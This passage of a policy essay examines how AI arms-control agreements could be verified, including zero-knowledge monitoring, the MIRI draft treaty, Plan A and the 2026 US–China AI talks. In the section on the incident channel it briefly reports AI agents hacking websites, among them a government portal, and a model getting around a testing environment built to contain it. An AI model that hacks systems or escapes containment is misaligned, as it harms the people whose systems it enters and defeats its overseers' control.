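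Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself. When the host provides less data, its compliance is more in doubt, domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks expose more. Better technology can therefore reduce the chance of a deal. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the host should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but doesn't think it shows that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

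Defenders of verification reply that a monitor does not have to receive the underlying data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. A meter that takes two readings a second produces 63 million readings a year, whereas a device inside the site that sends out only "compliant" or "not compliant" each month produces twelve results. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a physics experiment on the same idea, testing how inspectors could confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside a sealed part of a computer, where it examines private files and releases only a signed verdict. In tests, the auditor correctly distinguished files that met the rules from files that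 did not.

This reply is convincing for a site that keeps passing. But a "not compliant" result won't persuade anyone by itself, and the investigation that follows will expose much more. A host that expects false alarms has to take that exposure into account. The host must also trust the device to send nothing extra, and the monitor must trust it to report compliance accurately. Narrow outputs reduce what a rival learns through the agreement, but as Daley points out, they don't limit what its spies learn elsewhere.

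### Two draft agreements

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. Both plans would start with the United States and China and then bring in other countries, but they treat secrets in opposite ways.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
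|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades | Slow progress so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| Training | None above 10²⁴ calculations; approval and monitoring from 10²² | Continues, but without a rapid "intelligence explosion" |
| Chips | Groups larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only in monitored sites | States declare large data centres, which hold about 99 percent of AI compute |
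| Research | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Almost all of it public |
| If a state breaks the deal | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the project | Destruction of data centres built since the deal began |

The limits in the MIRI draft are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already in use, took about four times as much training compute as the draft would allow, and 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, then visit less often as engineers developed tamper-resistant devices. This order suits the current technology, but inspections would be most intrusive when trust is lowest. Scher and colleagues therefore also set out a staged version that builds up slowly from current conditions. If its early stages required only notifications and joint tests of equipment,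 they would be confidence-building measures, and a government could try them without accepting a halt.

Under Plan A, outsiders could see nearly everything that a company's own researchers see, except the finished models' weights and customers' data, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author evaluates AI companies for the research group METR. Anyone could then check directly whether a company followed a rule. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, so monitors would still have to confirm that they did nothing else. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, write that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap, but companies would lose some of their most valuable property, and the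 United States would lose much of its lead. The METR evaluator expects governments to accept, at most, a more limited system of outside audits.

Openness could also make limits on compute less effective. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that public research would spread efficient algorithms until people could build superintelligence without large data centres, and proposed that cleared American and Chinese researchers share the work in secret. Another reader replied that both governments would then have the algorithms and could secretly use them. Neither public nor secret research fully avoids this problem, because compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve.

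*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for offering no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying data centres. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a promising discovery in 2031 and governments disagree about whether to allow it. A threat to destroy data centres is hard to believe in a dispute that small. The threat still has a purpose, because carrying it out would remove the extra compute that, in Gan's model, makes a pause harder to police each year.

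The planners themselves doubt that governments will adopt Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5 to 20 percent for this plan or something like it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* quotes individual authors' odds of 3 to 15 percent, along with their estimate of a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. Kokotajlo now favours a first step that needs no agreement, in which the United States would regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. By Kydd's reasoning, slowing down first could be a convincing costly signal. But Kokotajlo also expects it to slow China, which depends heavily on American progress. The United States would then lose less of its lead, which makes the step safer but less convincing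 as a signal.

### When the limits should end

Finke looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover how a single member can leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new international organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit on training compute in steps. Those conditions should reflect the real danger, leave states some control over their own policy, and be clear enough that everyone can tell when developers have met them. These aims conflict because a date is easy to verify but isn't a measure of safety, while a panel of experts could judge safety but might disagree with the governments that appointed it.

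Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because it matches the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre, so members could still respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Monitors would have to watch for companies preparing to race as soon as the limits expire.

### Which refusals the tools could remove

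Monitoring tools can be most useful to a government that wants a limit but fears exposing its code, customers or military work. It could accept a power meter, speed limits on connections between groups of chips, or a device that reports only whether it is complying, and it could disclose its sites in stages. Power meters and slower connections need the least new technology, although neither has been proven against a state determined to evade them. A government that fears false accusations could agree if the parties had jointly tested the tools' error rates and settled the steps required between an alarm and a finding of violation.

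Governments would still have other objections even if every device worked. A government may feel that a sealed device violates its sovereignty as much as an inspector would. One that fears an attack may not want to confirm which sites matter most, regardless of what the monitors learn about the computing inside them.

Harack and colleagues write that verification can "transform strategic deadlocks into viable compromises". They use "deadlocks" to mean the prisoner's dilemma, which monitoring can solve, not a government's preference for a race. Monitoring cannot change that preference or keep a government in a deal it has decided to leave, as the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement showed.

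## The US–China talks on AI, 2023 to December 2026

Monitoring equipment becomes useful once two governments want to negotiate a limit on AI development, but talks between the United States and China have so far been much less ambitious. In November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps limited AI development or gave either side a way to check what the other was doing.

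### From the Beijing summit to the slowdown appeals

President Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Before the summit, the White House science office had accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls had not eased either, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

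In July, Reuters reported that the first round would take place before Xi's visit to Washington that autumn, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted talks because they feared falling behind. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

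Meanwhile, some people in the American debate were calling for slower development. A public statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He accepted that slowing AI would eventually require cooperation with China. Asked about the proposal on CBS News, he said the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

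Chinese ministries and state-run newspapers criticised the appeals. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook".

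Individual Chinese analysts made the argument in more detail. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, telecoms expert Ma Jihua told Qi (2026) that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps running. He was describing a prisoner's dilemma. Xiang Ligang, another telecoms commentator, objected that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

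American officials rejected the appeals for a different reason. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be held accountable for what they build, but also to stay ahead. Before Xi's visit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi did not confirm this in his public remarks at the White House, where he called for keeping AI under human control.

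### The September agreement

The two governments announced their agreement on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Each provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which is "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

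China's commerce ministry said the two countries had already held a first exchange on AI during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade negotiations, led the exchange. Discussing AI in the same forum as trade makes it easier to exchange concessions between the two subjects, but a dispute over tariffs or chips can also delay the AI talks.

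As the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Beijing's text still used "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. One government's account of a joint agreement is therefore weak evidence until the other confirms it.

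Over the next month, Chinese officials described aims beyond an incident channel. Guo said on 28 September that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 23 October, foreign minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should discuss global rules and standards as well as guard against risks, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. Bessent's narrower list covered AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

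The most specific agenda came from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the November round define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. The account's staff had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, but the agenda is not an official Chinese proposal.

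### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent set out American plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgement in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether it was working yet.

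On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

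Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This went further than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but not military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Given September's disagreement over the name of the technology, the military pledge is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

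The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what they were, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump had refused any brakes in September, so these remarks were a real change of tone, but they are too vague to count as a change of policy.

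The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. A Caixin opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as upcoming. Whether the two sides met on 27 November is unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Neither leader has publicly tied the guardrails to that meeting. The trade truce has a firmer deadline, 10 January 2027, and may take priority over AI.

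### Whether anyone has asked for inspections

There is no publicly known proposal to either government for inspections of AI facilities, and no publicly known refusal by either. The September texts mention only talks and a channel. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military pledge. Inspections may have been proposed privately, but a lack of public statements about them is not a refusal. Soviet leaders rejected specific proposals from American negotiators, while the AI talks have not publicly reached the stage of specific inspection proposals.

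Two statements could be mistaken for positions on foreign inspections. Trump said "I'm not looking to open it up" after saying he did not want to "integrate" with China. The remark suggests reluctance to share technology, and perhaps to admit Chinese inspectors, but he was not responding to a proposal for inspections. CNA reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated, but that concerns how each country supervises its own industry. China relies on legal duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing, and a government could keep all of these whether or not it admitted foreign inspectors to data centres.

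Even without an agreement, many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine. American researchers can therefore study what these models can do, whereas Chinese researchers cannot examine the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic in the same way. But a published model does not reveal how many chips its developer has or what else those chips are training, and monitors would need to know both to verify a limit on compute.

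Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would reveal even less, because a laboratory can explain how it tests a model without letting anyone else test it. The reporting rules that 玉渊谭天 suggested would reveal more, but each side would still be reporting on itself. The Soviet Union also reported on itself under the Biological Weapons Convention, and its declarations left out its weapons programme.

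### What the statements show about preferences

Most of the American objections are to the United States slowing down while China advances. Johnson feared a moratorium that China would not join, and so did Amodei, though he favoured slowing down. It is unclear from their statements how they would rank a mutual slowdown that each side could verify. Even Bessent's demand that the United States stay ahead is compatible with a mutual slowdown, since a freeze on both sides would preserve whatever lead it has.

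Trump's statements are better evidence of deadlock. He said after Shenzhen that "Whoever wins SI wins", and a president who believes that and expects to win has little reason to want a pause. But he also welcomed moderate regulation, so his statements are at most evidence of deadlock over a slowdown. They don't rule out agreement on banning one dangerous use or requiring large training runs to be declared.

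The lead that Trump cites as a reason to refuse would also make a pause less dangerous. In Gan's model, a pause requires less monitoring when the leader has more time to respond to a breakout. If the United States really is a year or more ahead, it could therefore pause more safely than a country with a rival close behind.

Chinese commentators think the lead is much smaller. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. This figure measures the gap in test scores and the other measures it in months, so both could be accurate. Still, if American leaders expect to win and Chinese leaders expect to catch up soon, each side may demand more than the other will concede. Fearon describes this kind of disagreement about relative strength.

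The Chinese statements condemning the September appeals fit both a government that wanted mutual restraint but suspected a trick and one that had no intention of stopping while behind. Amodei's essay was no help in telling these motives apart because it called for restraint and tighter chip controls together. Combining them makes some sense, since a leader with a longer lead can slow down without losing it, but to a Chinese official the combination looks the same as a plan to keep China behind. A better test would be an offer to ease some controls in return for a limit that both sides could check. If Beijing turned that down too, distrust of American motives would be a less convincing explanation.

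Another possibility is that one or both governments think the danger is small. Trump has called AI "almost completely good" and said it has "some bad elements". CNA says Chinese policymakers treat AI as powerful but governable. Since early 2026, they have pushed companies to use it in every industry.

Chinese regulators have nevertheless written starkly about losing control of AI. A 2024 safety framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version added that its intelligence might leap suddenly. An expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival. In 2023, Chinese companies also held back chatbots for months while officials finished the rules for them. Beijing is therefore willing to delay deployment when it controls the terms, but its domestic rules are weak evidence of whether it would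 accept a limit on training negotiated with Washington.

If a government underestimates the risk, new evidence of the danger could do more to change its position than reassurance about the other side's motives.

Bargaining makes all of these statements less reliable. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that Washington would not permit rules that destroyed AI's potential, but told Fox News that he wanted to work with Xi on reasonable rules. The first remark suited an audience of governments that might regulate American companies, and the second followed a meeting that he wanted to present as a success. Chinese officials have their own reason to stress global rules and the United Nations, where China has more support than in a private negotiation with Washington. Confidence in winning best explains the American position, and distrust combined with the wish to catch up best explains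 the Chinese one. However, neither government has said publicly how it would rank a mutual limit that both could verify.

### The agreed measures as signals

As costly signals, the 2026 measures are weak.

| Measure | Cost to each government | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials' time | Nothing |
| Incident channel | Little to set up; potentially more to use | Nothing |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Unclear without definitions | Possibly some military uses |
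| "Joint guardrails" | None so far | Nothing so far |

The incident channel is the most useful of the four. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British testing environment meant to contain it. If agents like these entered a power company's network in the other country, that country's government might mistake the intrusion for an attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model shows why being able to explain such an event matters.

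Agreeing to the channel reveals little about what either government wants from the race, because a government determined to win also wants to avoid an accidental war. Using the channel could reveal more, just as the 1986 Stockholm agreement became more informative once Soviet officers had admitted American inspectors. A government that sends an honest warning reveals to its rival that a model has failed, and perhaps what the model can do. If it reported an embarrassing incident that the rival had not noticed, it would be putting itself at a real disadvantage. Even such a report would show only that the government took accidents seriously, not that it wanted to limit development.

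No published rule currently requires a government to report an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The reporting deadlines and consequences suggested by 玉渊谭天 would give governments more reason to report if the other side could find out about the incident another way.

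The military pledge would set a limit if both governments confirmed it and defined its terms. Human involvement could mean approving a whole operation once or approving every strike in it, and the second would constrain an army far more. Outsiders would struggle to verify either kind of approval, because it happens inside a command system that no army wants to open to its rival.

### What the chip rule tells Beijing

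The restrictions of 16 November cost more than anything the two governments agreed to do, and Chinese officials can also treat them as evidence of American intentions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. American enforcement now targets both, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The restrictions therefore threaten up to about two fifths of the compute in that forecast, depending on how strictly Washington enforces them.

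The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue for the United States, so it was cutting China's access to compute in the same month that it invited China to cooperate on risk. This makes it harder for Chinese leaders to treat the rule as the work of hardliners outside the talks. A comment by Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, would allow that reading. He said that Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

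Security concerns and domestic politics could explain the rule without any American intent to prevent an AI agreement. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule also followed Republican losses in the midterm elections and a scandal over alleged chip smuggling and the head of Nvidia, both of which strengthened advocates of tighter controls. A Chinese official could accept these explanations and still conclude that the United States intends to win the competition over AI.

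The rule is a flawed way to get China to accept limits. In his reported remarks, Bessent named nothing that China could do about AI to have the controls lifted, so the controls give Beijing no new reason to show restraint.

The controls could also make a later agreement harder to monitor. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own chips. A separate Chinese industry would create a second supply chain that only Beijing could see. But Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and in Gan's model a follower with less compute takes longer to exploit a breakout. The controls could therefore lengthen the response window while making an agreement less likely.

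China's commerce ministry said that the rule violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need. Letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate, so the extension shows some restraint. But the extension concerns the trade truce, and Xi has reasons to want calm before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, so it is little evidence of whether Beijing would limit AI.

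### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Optimism about the talks rests mainly on their potential to prevent accidents. The researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction", because neither government has a clear way to assure the other that an intrusion by runaway agents is not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also reports the view of Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. On this account, his confidence makes smaller measures possible, even though it also makes a slowdown unattractive.

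Others expect small successes to build trust. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that starting with something relatively easy could help, though his example was farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. A shared requirement of that kind would be the first outcome of the talks that limits what companies can deploy.

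Some commentators doubt the channel will work even for its narrow purpose. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer the call. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports human control of military AI but says it needs clear rules on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure may otherwise defer to the AI. Liao expects fatal mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider.

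Chan thinks that talks are possible, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The events of 2026 support both judgements. Washington and Beijing easily agreed on a channel that required neither to give anything up, and within two months one of them had imposed new chip restrictions on the other. The two governments could answer Wu's questions without a treaty. They could publish a definition of an incident and name the offices at each end of the channel without limiting any training runs. If they can't manage that, there is little reason to expect them to agree on inspectors.
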